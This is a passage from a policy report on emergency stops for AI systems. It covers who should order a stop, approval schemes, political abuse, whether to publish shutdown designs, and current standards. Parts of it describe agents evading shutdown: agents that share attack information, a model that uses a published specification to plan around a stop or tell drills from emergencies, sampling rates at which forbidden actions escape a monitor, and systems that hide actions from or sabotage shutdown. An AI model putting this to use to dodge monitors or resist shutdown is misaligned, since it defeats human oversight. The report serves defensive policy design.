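No single organisation is likely to know all four numbers. The developer has the logs of what its system is doing, though the Hugging Face breach showed that a developer can miss the warning signs. Intelligence agencies may know that a hostile group is trying to use a model. Banks and hospitals know best how much an interruption would harm them.

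Officials can work out much of this beforehand. Developers could tell a regulator which essential services depend on each model, and the regulator could estimate C and H for a few kinds of emergency. During an emergency, officials would then have to estimate only p and e.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help with those two estimates when someone finds a way around a model's safeguards. It would score four things:

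- how much ability the technique adds to what existing tools can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The last two affect p. The first affects e, since a low score means attackers have substitutes. The scale would not help with a system that acts on its own. The companies writing the scale would also be the ones subject to stop orders, so an independent body would have to check the scores.

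In the fastest emergencies, even a quick estimate may take too long. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdowns with the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers choose those conditions in advance. Regulators and developers could also agree in advance that certain events, such as an AI system's confirmed entry into an outsider's computers, justify a short pause without a new estimate.

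### Who should hold the power?

| Holder | What it knows | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its logs, models and safeguards | Minutes | Loses revenue by stopping |
| Cloud provider | Which machines a customer uses, but little about what they are doing | Minutes to hours | May have a financial interest in the developer or its rivals |
| Government agency | Intelligence about attackers and essential services | Hours | Open to political pressure |
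| Court | What the parties tell it | Hours to weeks | May act too late |
| Several of these jointly | What they share with each other | As fast as the last approval needed | May disagree |

The developer is the natural first choice to order a stop because it can act fastest and most precisely, but it can also decline to act. An unnamed official claimed that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

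Customers may not want the developer to have sole control either. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that an army cannot let a private company hold a kill switch over technology its operations rely on, especially when the two distrust each other. According to Krikorian, a White House national-security memo also opposes letting companies disable AI that soldiers depend on unless the government knows and approves. A developer that hosts a model can always switch it off, so the law can only govern when the developer is allowed to. Waiting for an official's approval would slow an urgent stop, so military systems might need different rules from a public chatbot.

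Amazon's part in the June episode shows why a cloud provider would be an awkward choice to hold the power to order a stop. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power, and employs the researchers who found the weakness. It also sells its own AI models. Its report may have been sound, but a company with so many interests should not decide alone.

A court is more independent, but it has to wait for someone to bring a case. Even so, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that the realistic way to force a power shutdown on an unwilling American company is to go to court. They found that if a system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because on-site generators or batteries kept data centres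 running when the grid supply failed in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

### Requiring two approvals out of three

Joint control can make a stop both more available and harder to misuse. Suppose that each possible holder is available 90% of the time and compromised 5% of the time. "Compromised" here means that the holder would approve an unjustified stop, whether because of hacking, bribery or political pressure. If any two of three holders can order a stop, the probability that at least two are available is

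0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

and the probability that at least two are compromised is

0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 ≈ 0.007

| Who must approve | A stop is possible | A wrongful stop is possible |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring two out of three holders to agree is better than relying on a single holder on both counts. The calculation assumes the holders fail independently, and real institutions may not. Suppose each is still compromised 5% of the time, but 2% of the time a single cause, such as pressure from the president, compromises all three at once. The chance of a wrongful stop then rises from 0.7% to about 2.3%. Three agencies that answer to the same president would therefore give much less protection than the table shows. The bureau that wrote the June letter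 and the centre that assessed the risk both belong to the Commerce Department.

The developer is also a poor choice for one of the three holders. It can stop its own system without anyone's approval, so a compulsory order matters only when the developer refuses or cannot be reached. The other two holders would then both have to approve, and there is only an 81% chance that both are available. A better group might be an agency, a judge on call and an independent technical assessor, who could test whether the danger is real. The judge could not do that alone.

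Getting a second approval takes time, so a law could let one holder order a pause of, say, 24 hours and require a second approval only to extend it. A compromised holder acting alone could then cause only a day's outage, provided the law also barred repeated one-day orders on the same evidence.

### Political abuse

The administration was already fighting Anthropic when it issued the June order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with it. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this shows that officials invented the danger, and they lifted the controls within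 three weeks. But a neutral observer could not rule out a grudge, because the department had published neither its evidence nor a general standard.

The way the dispute ended also raises the concern that companies may give up more than any law requires if they fear an order. DW reports that Lutnick's letter tied the end of the restrictions to commitments Anthropic had made. Some of those commitments may be good policy, but the company made them while two of its main products were under government restrictions. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

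Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring published criteria that apply to every developer, written reasons for each order, short time limits, and approval by someone outside the executive branch. A court should be able to suspend an order as well as overturn it later. Some evidence will be secret, so a judge would need to see it in private.

The June letter relied on existing law, so the government could abuse its power to stop a model even if Congress granted no new one. Adding a new power with good safeguards would not prevent this if officials could still use export controls instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow appeals to the Secretary and then to a federal court, but it would leave officials that option. Congress could remove it by making the new procedure the only way to withdraw a hosted model from customers in the United States.

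### Services that depend on the model

The June withdrawal was a mild test of how a stop affects services that depend on a model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Withdrawing a model that had handled hospital records or bank payments for a year would be much more disruptive.

A hospital can reduce the damage from a stop by keeping a second model or a manual procedure ready and practising the changeover. A backup model should come from a different developer, because one order might cover several of a company's models. Customers can also negotiate contracts that require notice and help with switching. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's own technology chief should control the switch when a model is built into business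 software. Both need a kill switch, because the customer can stop its own agent without affecting anyone else, but only the vendor can stop a fault that affects all its customers.

This preparation makes stops easier to justify. If backups cut the cost of an interruption from $300 million to $100 million, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 3% to 1%. Regulators should therefore want essential services to have backups even if they expect to very rarely order a stop.

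An order can also exempt some users. Lutnick allowed organisations that defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, but only after two weeks. A regulator with a list of such organisations could exempt them on the first day. The exemption would be a mistake if the danger came from the model itself, since a model that was deceiving its users could also deceive those at a power company.

### Delay

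Every safeguard takes time, and a late stop prevents less harm. Suppose an attack lasts six days, like the one on Hugging Face, and does damage at a constant rate. A stop at the end of the third day prevents at most half of the damage, which doubles the threshold in the example from 3% to 6%. If most of the damage comes in the first hour, a stop that needs a hearing would prevent very little of it.

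Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to stop an attack in progress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. The suit came about four months after the Hugging Face breach, so it could not have halted that attack, though it may make developers more careful.

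Whoever can act fastest should act first, with the decision reviewed afterwards. The developer would pause the system as soon as one of the agreed events occurred, and an agency could impose a short pause if the developer refused. California's plan also puts review after the order. But the June deadline was so short that Anthropic had no time to find a way to spare its American users. Officials could avoid some of this disruption by asking developers in advance which groups of users they can separate and how long it would take.

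### Models run abroad

A government can directly order a stop only where it has legal authority or influence over the company involved. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot use export controls to prevent advanced AI from spreading, though it can regulate AI better at home. Krikorian notes that in the week of the June order, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released capable models that anyone could download. The British government gave a similar reason for rejecting an emergency shutdown power.

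The availability of comparable models abroad is a strong objection to withdrawing a model because of an ability that others share, but a weak objection to stopping a specific system that is out of control on known machines. If officials fear that criminals will use a model to find software flaws, a stop at home achieves little (e is small) when a comparable model is available abroad. But if a particular group of agents is attacking a hospital from servers in Virginia, a different model in Shanghai is irrelevant, and stopping those agents could end the attack unless they had already copied themselves elsewhere.

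A domestic order can also cut off users abroad, as the June order did. Some Europeans saw that order as proof that Washington held a kill switch over their economies. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that it was probably a response to a security problem, though perhaps a disproportionate one, rather than a deliberate move against allies. But a foreign hospital that relies on the model loses service whatever the motive for the order. Governments that depend on American models could ask for advance notice and for exemptions for essential services, but they would still need backups that Washington cannot switch off.

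## Does publishing the design of a stop mechanism make it safer?

A regulator that orders a stop relies on a mechanism it did not design. If the developer publishes the design, outside engineers can look for flaws before an emergency, but so can attackers. Computer-security researchers have argued about this trade-off for decades, and most favour open designs with secret keys. Their reasons apply to most of an AI stop mechanism, but less well to the monitoring that detects when a stop is needed.

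### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) translates it, is that the system "must not require secrecy", so that its owners come to no harm if an enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this more briefly, telling designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used".

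Suppose an attacker knows that a stop command needs signatures from two officials, what form the command takes and which servers receive it. The attacker still can't forge a command without the officials' keys. If a key leaks, the officials can replace it quickly, but engineers might need months to replace a leaked design.

Secrecy can be useful even if Kerckhoffs's principle is right. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how it works. The paper objects to relying mainly on secrecy, which can give designers a false sense of security and discourages the outside scrutiny that finds mistakes.

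### Does openness help attackers as much as defenders?

A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still decide not to publish. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), asked whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, started from a standard model of software testing. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. If the developer fixes each flaw as soon as somebody finds it, then after t hours of testing the chance of finding another in the next hour is roughly

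E ≈ K / t

K depends on the quality of the original code, and a lower K is better. Doubling the testing halves the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in any given hour.

Now suppose that the developer hides the design, which makes flaws λ times harder to find. Attackers work λ times more slowly. But if the defenders also have to test without the design, their t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours would have achieved with it. The two effects cancel:

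E ≈ (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

In this model, open and closed systems are equally secure. Anderson stresses in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the paper, that this holds only in an ideal world. He assumes that there are many independent flaws, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. The result is useful because it directs attention to whatever makes one more secure than the other in a particular case.

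Unequal access to the design is one thing that upsets it. If the defenders have the design and the attackers don't, E falls to K / (λt). The table shows the effect with invented figures of K = 50 and λ = 4. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

| Who has the design | Hours of testing by defenders | Average hours an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
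| Attackers and defenders | 10,000 | 200 |
| Neither | 10,000 | 200 |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 800 |
| Attackers only | 10,000 | 50 |
| Everyone, and publication brings in more testers | 40,000 | 800 |
| Everyone, and publication brings in many more testers | 100,000 | 2,000 |

A developer whose own staff do all the testing would lose an advantage by publishing. With λ at 4, publication makes the mechanism safer only if it more than quadruples effective testing. Anderson expected the users of a popular product to do far more testing than the company's own staff. One company's shutdown controller is unlikely to attract that much testing, but a specification that every large developer uses might. The model therefore supports publishing a shared specification more strongly than publishing one company's internal code.

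The quality of testing matters as well as the quantity. Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. Programmers may also write better code if they expect strangers to read it. But nobody benefits from a report the developer ignores. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM used to fix flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them.

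Attackers have an advantage when a system has a very large number of rare flaws, even if both sides have the design. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, which should take about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and so will probably miss the one the attacker finds. Developers can reduce the attacker's advantage by keeping the stop mechanism small and simple. A very small mechanism may have too few flaws for Anderson's averages to be a useful guide, but engineers can examine all of it.

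Secrecy can also let a weak design survive until many people depend on it. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors for about 20 years, but few people outside the payments industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson reports that the technology became largely ineffective. Publishing the attacks did immediate damage, but earlier scrutiny might have exposed the weaknesses before banks relied so heavily on the processors.

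### One attack or many?

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, asked when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, looks separately at how much disclosure helps each side and names each combination.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
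|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: secrecy makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders |

The right level of disclosure can differ for different facts about the same stop mechanism. Everyone knows that cutting the power stops a computer, so there is no point in hiding it. A specification for stop commands should be open source, because many companies could check and improve it. The location of a backup signing key should be secret, because it would help an attacker and hardly anyone else. If several developers use the same controller and one of them finds a flaw, that developer should warn the others before telling the public.

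*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why soldiers and programmers have different instincts about secrecy. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. Hidden defences therefore work best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned. Attacks on computers are usually easy to repeat. At the time, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems, and hackers could share a successful method worldwide within hours.

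Surveillance is different because an intruder may walk past a hidden camera many times without learning it is there, whereas he discovers a pit by falling into it. Swire therefore argues that defenders may have good reason to keep surveillance methods secret even when the rest of the system is open. His model ranks the effects as high or low. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that it doesn't attach numbers to them.

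AI agents can make attacks very easy to repeat. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information on their own message board. If one copy discovered a hidden feature of a stop mechanism, others might soon know about it. The monitor that watches the agents is more like Swire's camera, because an agent that doesn't set off an alarm doesn't find out how close it came.

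### What happened with the Clipper chip?

Critics of kill switches often cite the Clipper chip as a warning about backdoors, but the chip also tested whether keeping a design secret makes it safer. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police with legal authority listen in. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each encrypted call began with a copy of its own key, locked with another key known to the government. The government classified the cipher and put it in tamper-resistant hardware.

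The National Security Agency, which had designed the system, invited Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories and others to review a prototype card that used the same technology. Blaze was not paid for his review, according to Cyberwire Dispatch (1994). His paper *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. No available document described one of the features involved, and Blaze worked it out by testing the card, according to a mailing-list message, *Re: Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994).

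The government played down the result. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective. An AT&T spokesman said that the card let users access data that they couldn't access with the Clipper chip itself. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on the government's own review team, didn't think that the flaw undermined Clipper but was glad to know about it. The project had ended by 1996.

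The Clipper case is good evidence that secrecy does not reliably hide a flaw from someone who can test the device. It is weaker evidence for publishing designs. Blaze found the flaw because the agency gave him a card, so private review by outside experts can also work. The flaw was in the procedure around the cipher, and it doesn't show that the classified cipher was weak. Clipper's failure also can't be blamed entirely on secrecy, because many people objected to government access however well it worked.

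Clipper's users could also experiment with the hardware for as long as they liked. An outsider usually can't do that with a shutdown controller inside a data centre, but an AI agent that works there might be able to.

### What if the AI has read the specification?

Kerckhoffs imagined an enemy who steals the plans, but with AI, the system that people want to stop may have access to them. A published specification could end up in a model's training data, and an agent with internet access could look it up. A model cannot plan around a stop mechanism it has no information about. Publication might remove that protection and also help a model tell a shutdown drill from a real emergency.

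Supporters of publication reply that a mechanism that depends on being hidden from the system is already weak. An agent that works on the developer's computers may come across the documentation or see other agents stop. It may even have helped write the shutdown software. Developers can't yet reliably check what a model has learned, so they can't show that it hasn't learned about the mechanism. They also can't easily remove what it has learned. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, warned virologists seeking to protect dangerous research that security based on secrecy is generally "inherently fragile".

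In Anderson's model, which side is right depends on who can see the design. Suppose that an AI system can find it on the developer's servers, but the outside experts who do most of the testing can't see it. Secrecy then handicaps only the defenders. This is the case in the table where only attackers have the design, and the average time to find a flaw falls from 200 hours to 50. If secrecy instead keeps the design from the system, and the company's testers have it, publishing would cut the time from 800 hours to 200, unless it attracted more testers.

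The answer therefore depends on whether the system could learn the design anyway. It is safer to assume that a capable agent with wide access to the developer's network could. Secrecy may give some extra protection against a simple customer-service agent without that access, but such an agent is also less dangerous.

The reply is less convincing for parts of a mechanism that nobody yet knows how to make strong. Swire accepts that openness can do net harm when defenders have already fixed everything they can, because it reveals the remaining flaw without improving the defence. Monitoring may be such a case. In Anthropic's own test, its monitoring consistently missed half of the simulated attacks. Publishing the overall failure rate would help customers and regulators judge how far to trust the monitor, but publishing details of the missed attacks before Anthropic could detect them would mostly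 help attackers.

Publishing tests of the model itself can also make them less reliable. If a developer published every question in a shutdown test, a later model might train on them and pass without having learned to accept shutdown in other situations. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and finds no good parallel for this problem in security research. Developers can avoid the problem by publishing the method and results but keeping some test cases private.

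Random checks would let a developer publish more about its monitoring. Swire recommends randomness because it makes an attacker's earlier observations less useful. Suppose that a monitor inspects a random 10% of an agent's actions and always recognises a forbidden one. An agent that takes 50 forbidden actions has a 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%, chance of escaping detection, even if it knows the 10% rule. If the monitor recognises only half of the forbidden actions it inspects, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. The developer could therefore publish the rule and keep only the random choices secret, much as Kerckhoffs would publish a cipher and keep the key secret. But a single forbidden action would escape detection at least 90% of the time, so random checks are not enough where one action could be catastrophic.

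### What to publish and what to withhold

These arguments suggest the following division.

| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Design: what a stop command does, in what order, and what it can't reach | Everyone |
| Source code that many companies share | Everyone |
| One company's own source code | Outside reviewers at least |
| Test results, including failures | Everyone, after urgent repairs |
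| Conditions for use: who may order a stop, and on what evidence | Everyone |
| Flaws that nobody has repaired yet | The developers concerned and the regulator, until a deadline |
| Detection thresholds and unused test cases | The developer and independent auditors |
| Keys, passwords and other credentials | Only the people and machines that need them |

A published design should include the mechanism's limits. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* argues that designers should say what a system does not protect against as clearly as what it does protect against. If the furniture retailer knows that ending inference won't cancel orders its agent has already placed, it can prepare to cancel them itself.

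Conditions for use and detection thresholds are easy to confuse. A developer might announce, as a condition for use, that it will pause any agent that enters an outsider's computer without permission. Customers, courts and regulators could then hold it to that promise. The exact number of suspicious log-ins that triggers an alarm is a threshold, and publishing it would show an attacker how many they could make without being detected. An independent auditor should still check the threshold, because a developer could otherwise set it so high that the alarm almost never sounds.

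Auditors also need to question companies' reasons for secrecy. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between security and competitive motives for withholding information. A developer might say its controller is too sensitive to show anyone when it mainly wants to keep the design from rivals or avoid embarrassment.

Security researchers usually handle unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The deadline matters because companies may otherwise do nothing. Anderson once gave a vendor nine months, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about which of them was to blame. Legal bans can backfire. In February 2003, Citibank sought a court order to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing flaws in cash-machine systems. They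 published in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times.

### What would the AI Kill Switch Act make public?

The U.S. House bill H.R. 9917 would have CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, use a public website to post general, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. But non-public information that companies submit under the bill would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, and from similar state, local and tribal laws.

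Public standards are consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since outside engineers could criticise them and companies could improve them. But the bill doesn't specify how detailed they must be, so CISA could publish anything from a technical specification to a page of general advice. Companies also wouldn't have to follow them, so a hospital could read how a stop mechanism should work without learning whether its supplier's mechanism works that way.

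The secrecy clause would rightly protect keys, thresholds and unrepaired flaws. But it covers information based on whether it is already public, rather than whether releasing it would be dangerous. A report that a shutdown had failed three times in a year would therefore get the same protection as a signing key, even after the company had repaired the fault.

The bill would require companies to report cases in which a system hid its actions from a shutdown mechanism or sabotaged a shutdown instruction. Other developers would urgently need to know about these cases, but the bill doesn't require CISA to warn them. After ordering a stop, the Secretary of Homeland Security would send Congress a report, but it wouldn't have to cover how well the mechanism had worked.

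Companies could still publish their own results under the clause. Its exemption limits what people can demand from the government, and the wording doesn't forbid the Secretary from publishing a summary, though other laws protect trade secrets.

Swire criticised a similar exemption in 2001, when Congressmen Davis and Moran proposed one for information about the security of critical infrastructure. He objected that:

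- companies could use the exemption to hide information that they would have shared anyway;
- protection from liability, which the proposal also included, would reduce their incentive to improve security;
- officials could not pass a warning to the public without the company's permission, although agencies already tend to be too secretive.

H.R. 9917 contains no protection from liability and doesn't require a company's permission, so only the first objection fully applies to it. That objection is stronger here because H.R. 9917 requires companies to report incidents, while the Davis-Moran proposal was meant to encourage voluntary sharing. Companies might still give more detail than the law requires if their reports are kept secret.

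Swire also describes a narrower exemption, suggested by James Dempsey, that would cover information only if the company shared it with others in its industry as well as with the government. Congress could adapt this by having CISA promptly warn other developers about any flaw that might affect them. It could also require a public summary of each failed shutdown, with keys and thresholds removed, after the repair or after a fixed period such as 90 days. To get regular test results as well as accident reports, Congress would first have to require companies to test their mechanisms, which the bill does not do.

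## Which published standards for stopping machines and AI exist?

If CISA had to write shutdown standards under H.R. 9917, it could start from the standards factories already use. A technical standard sets out a recognised body's rules or guidance on how to design, test or manage something. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires it. Machine standards specify what an emergency stop must do, while AI standards mostly describe how a company should plan for one.

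### The emergency stop on a machine

The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, sets the rules for the red emergency button on industrial machines in ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override the machine's other functions. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. An inspector can check all this by pressing the button.

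The standard also sets a minimum reliability of fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 38 years of continuous operation. It leaves the maximum stopping time to the designer, who has to work out a safe time from the risks of the particular machine. No single limit would suit every machine, because a heavy flywheel can't stop as fast as a small conveyor belt.

Besides cutting the power, an emergency stop may reverse or limit a movement, apply a brake or shield people from radiation, according to the scope statement of the ISO standard. The standard exempts hand-held machines and any machine that an emergency stop would not make safer. Under the standard, an emergency stop button supplements guards and other protection, so a manufacturer can't leave out a guard because the machine has a button.

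A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains what each does to a motor, and wenglor's *Stop Category* adds that only the first two are allowed in an emergency. The American standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

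To see what they would mean for AI, suppose the furniture retailer's agent is moving an order for 400 chairs to a cheaper supplier. It has cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one when somebody calls for a stop.

| Category | What happens to a motor | What would happen to the agent | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the motor coasts or a brake stops it | Its program ends and its credentials stop working at once; no chairs are on order | Yes |
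| 1 | The motor slows to a standstill under control, then power goes off | It places the new order or restores the old one, then loses its credentials | Yes |
| 2 | The motor slows to a standstill but keeps its power | It finishes or undoes the step, then waits with its credentials still valid | No |

An immediate stop can also be dangerous. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep people away from a machine while it coasts, because it can still injure them after the power is off. Work that an agent has already sent to other companies can likewise continue after a stop. Programmers can make some immediate stops safer by grouping changes so that a database either completes or undoes them all. That wouldn't help the retailer, because its two orders are with different companies.

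A controlled stop avoids leaving jobs half-finished, but gives a misbehaving system more time. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute can take ten more during a 30-second delay. A group of 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, could take 7,000. The delay is also risky if the shutdown depends on the system's cooperation. In a category 1 stop, as Wenglor describes it, the power goes off after a set delay. Similarly, an independent timer could revoke an AI agent's credentials after 30 seconds, whether or not the agent had finished. A separate, ordinary program could also tidy up the open tasks, so that the model took no further part. If an agent was already attacking someone, an immediate stop would usually be better, even if some orders were lost.

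### What the AI standards specify

Among the published standards, IEEE 7009 sounds closest to an emergency stop. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, and covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, meaning design that leaves a system in a safe condition when something goes wrong. IEEE (2024) published it on July 5, 2024, and lists it as active. Its stated scope is to provide a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms.

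IEEE's original plan for its *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* included clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a system that did badly. The published version's scope statement omits both, and it doesn't commit the standard to a pass mark or a maximum time to stop. A scope statement is only a summary, though, so the standard may still contain useful tests. In November 2024 IEEE approved a follow-on project by the same working group.

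ISO and the IEC take a broader approach in TS 8200, published in April 2024. It is a technical specification, a type of document they use when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes it as a basic framework covering:

- whether people can observe what state a system is in, and how it moves to another state;
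- how control passes from one party to another, and what the handover costs;
- how to deal with uncertainty during the handover;
- how to verify and validate that the controls work.

These questions are useful for the purchasing agent because its operator needs to know whether it is idle, waiting for a supplier or halfway through a change before choosing how to stop it. The contents list in ISO/IEC's final draft also has a heading for the side effects of a change of state, which would include the missing chairs. But the scope gives no figure that a system must meet, so two companies could use the framework to set and test very different limits.

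Another ISO/IEC document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for public comment as a draft until February 16, 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance rather than requirements.

### The European draft on human oversight

The European Union needs more precise standards because its AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure from December 2027. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards meant to translate this requirement into technical specifications. The one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. The German standards body DIN opened it for comment from August 7 to October 7, 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

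The draft's table of contents, which DIN has posted, is the most specific of any AI document covered here. It lists separate clauses on functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and on moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover "reaction timeframe" and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The draft also covers tests for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

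The clause on reaction time comes under risk management, which suggests that each provider would work out how quickly somebody must be able to react to its system, as a machine's designer does under ISO 13850. A single limit would hardly work for both a program that ranks job applicants and one that helps to run a power grid. An auditor could test the system against the provider's figure, although the provider would have an incentive to choose an easy one.

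The draft may become final without much further change. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their AI standards by letting some skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on such a draft would be held over for the next version. If an engineer found a flaw in the rules for reaching a safe state, the standard might therefore be published with the flaw and corrected later. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

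One European AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It concerns how a company organises and documents its work, so it can support a stop mechanism but can't show that the mechanism works.

### Has the United States begun a standard for stopping agents?

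American agencies have published advice on stopping AI agents, but no dedicated standard. On October 16, 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the government's first such effort. The agencies advise developers to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. They also recommend that in an incident, the affected agents should shut down automatically, similar ones should pause, and staff should revoke any credentials the affected agents reached.

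The most testable advice is that, before resuming work after an incident, a developer should confirm that its shutdown mechanisms function and that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The practices don't specify how fast a shutdown must be or how often it must succeed. They are also written for agents that depart from their instructions on their own. Their definition of a control incident excludes an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden command, though its operator would need to stop it just as quickly.

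MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and convene a task group on monitoring and containing AI agents. Participants in the workshop behind these plans warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is meant to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can operate securely and work together.

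Congress could give NIST a clearer instruction. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would have NIST write standards for finding, identifying and monitoring AI agents, and for revoking their access "at any time", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The revocation standards would cover credentials, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

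*AIGCSEP* (Howlett, 2026) describes a governance system with an emergency stop that authorised people could use within their own jurisdictions. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires on December 10, 2026 unless Howlett renews it.

A testable standard for AI agents could start from the "stand-down drill" in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. It must test them as a team, because agents that stop reliably on their own may behave differently together. A standard could also set figures. For example, it could require that no new action reaches an outside service more than ten seconds after the command in 299 consecutive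 drills, the number needed to show 99% reliability.

### Paying to read a standard

Anyone can read a published standard, but they often have to pay for it. Standards bodies own the copyright and use sales to help fund their work.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Price of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7009 | Active | From €73.90 at DIN; free through IEEE's own GET Program |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Current | 1,385 Swedish kronor as a PDF from the Swedish standards body |
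| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft; comments closed in February | From €74.40 |
| DIN EN 18229-3 | Draft; comments closed in October | From €105.20 |
| US agencies' ten practices | Published in October; voluntary | Free |

These prices are trivial for a large developer but matter more to a journalist or volunteer who wants to check a company's claims, especially since one standard usually refers to several others. A standard may also be free to read without this being obvious, as with IEEE 7009. BSI, the British standards body, offers the European draft online for people to read and comment on, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* page showed four comments.

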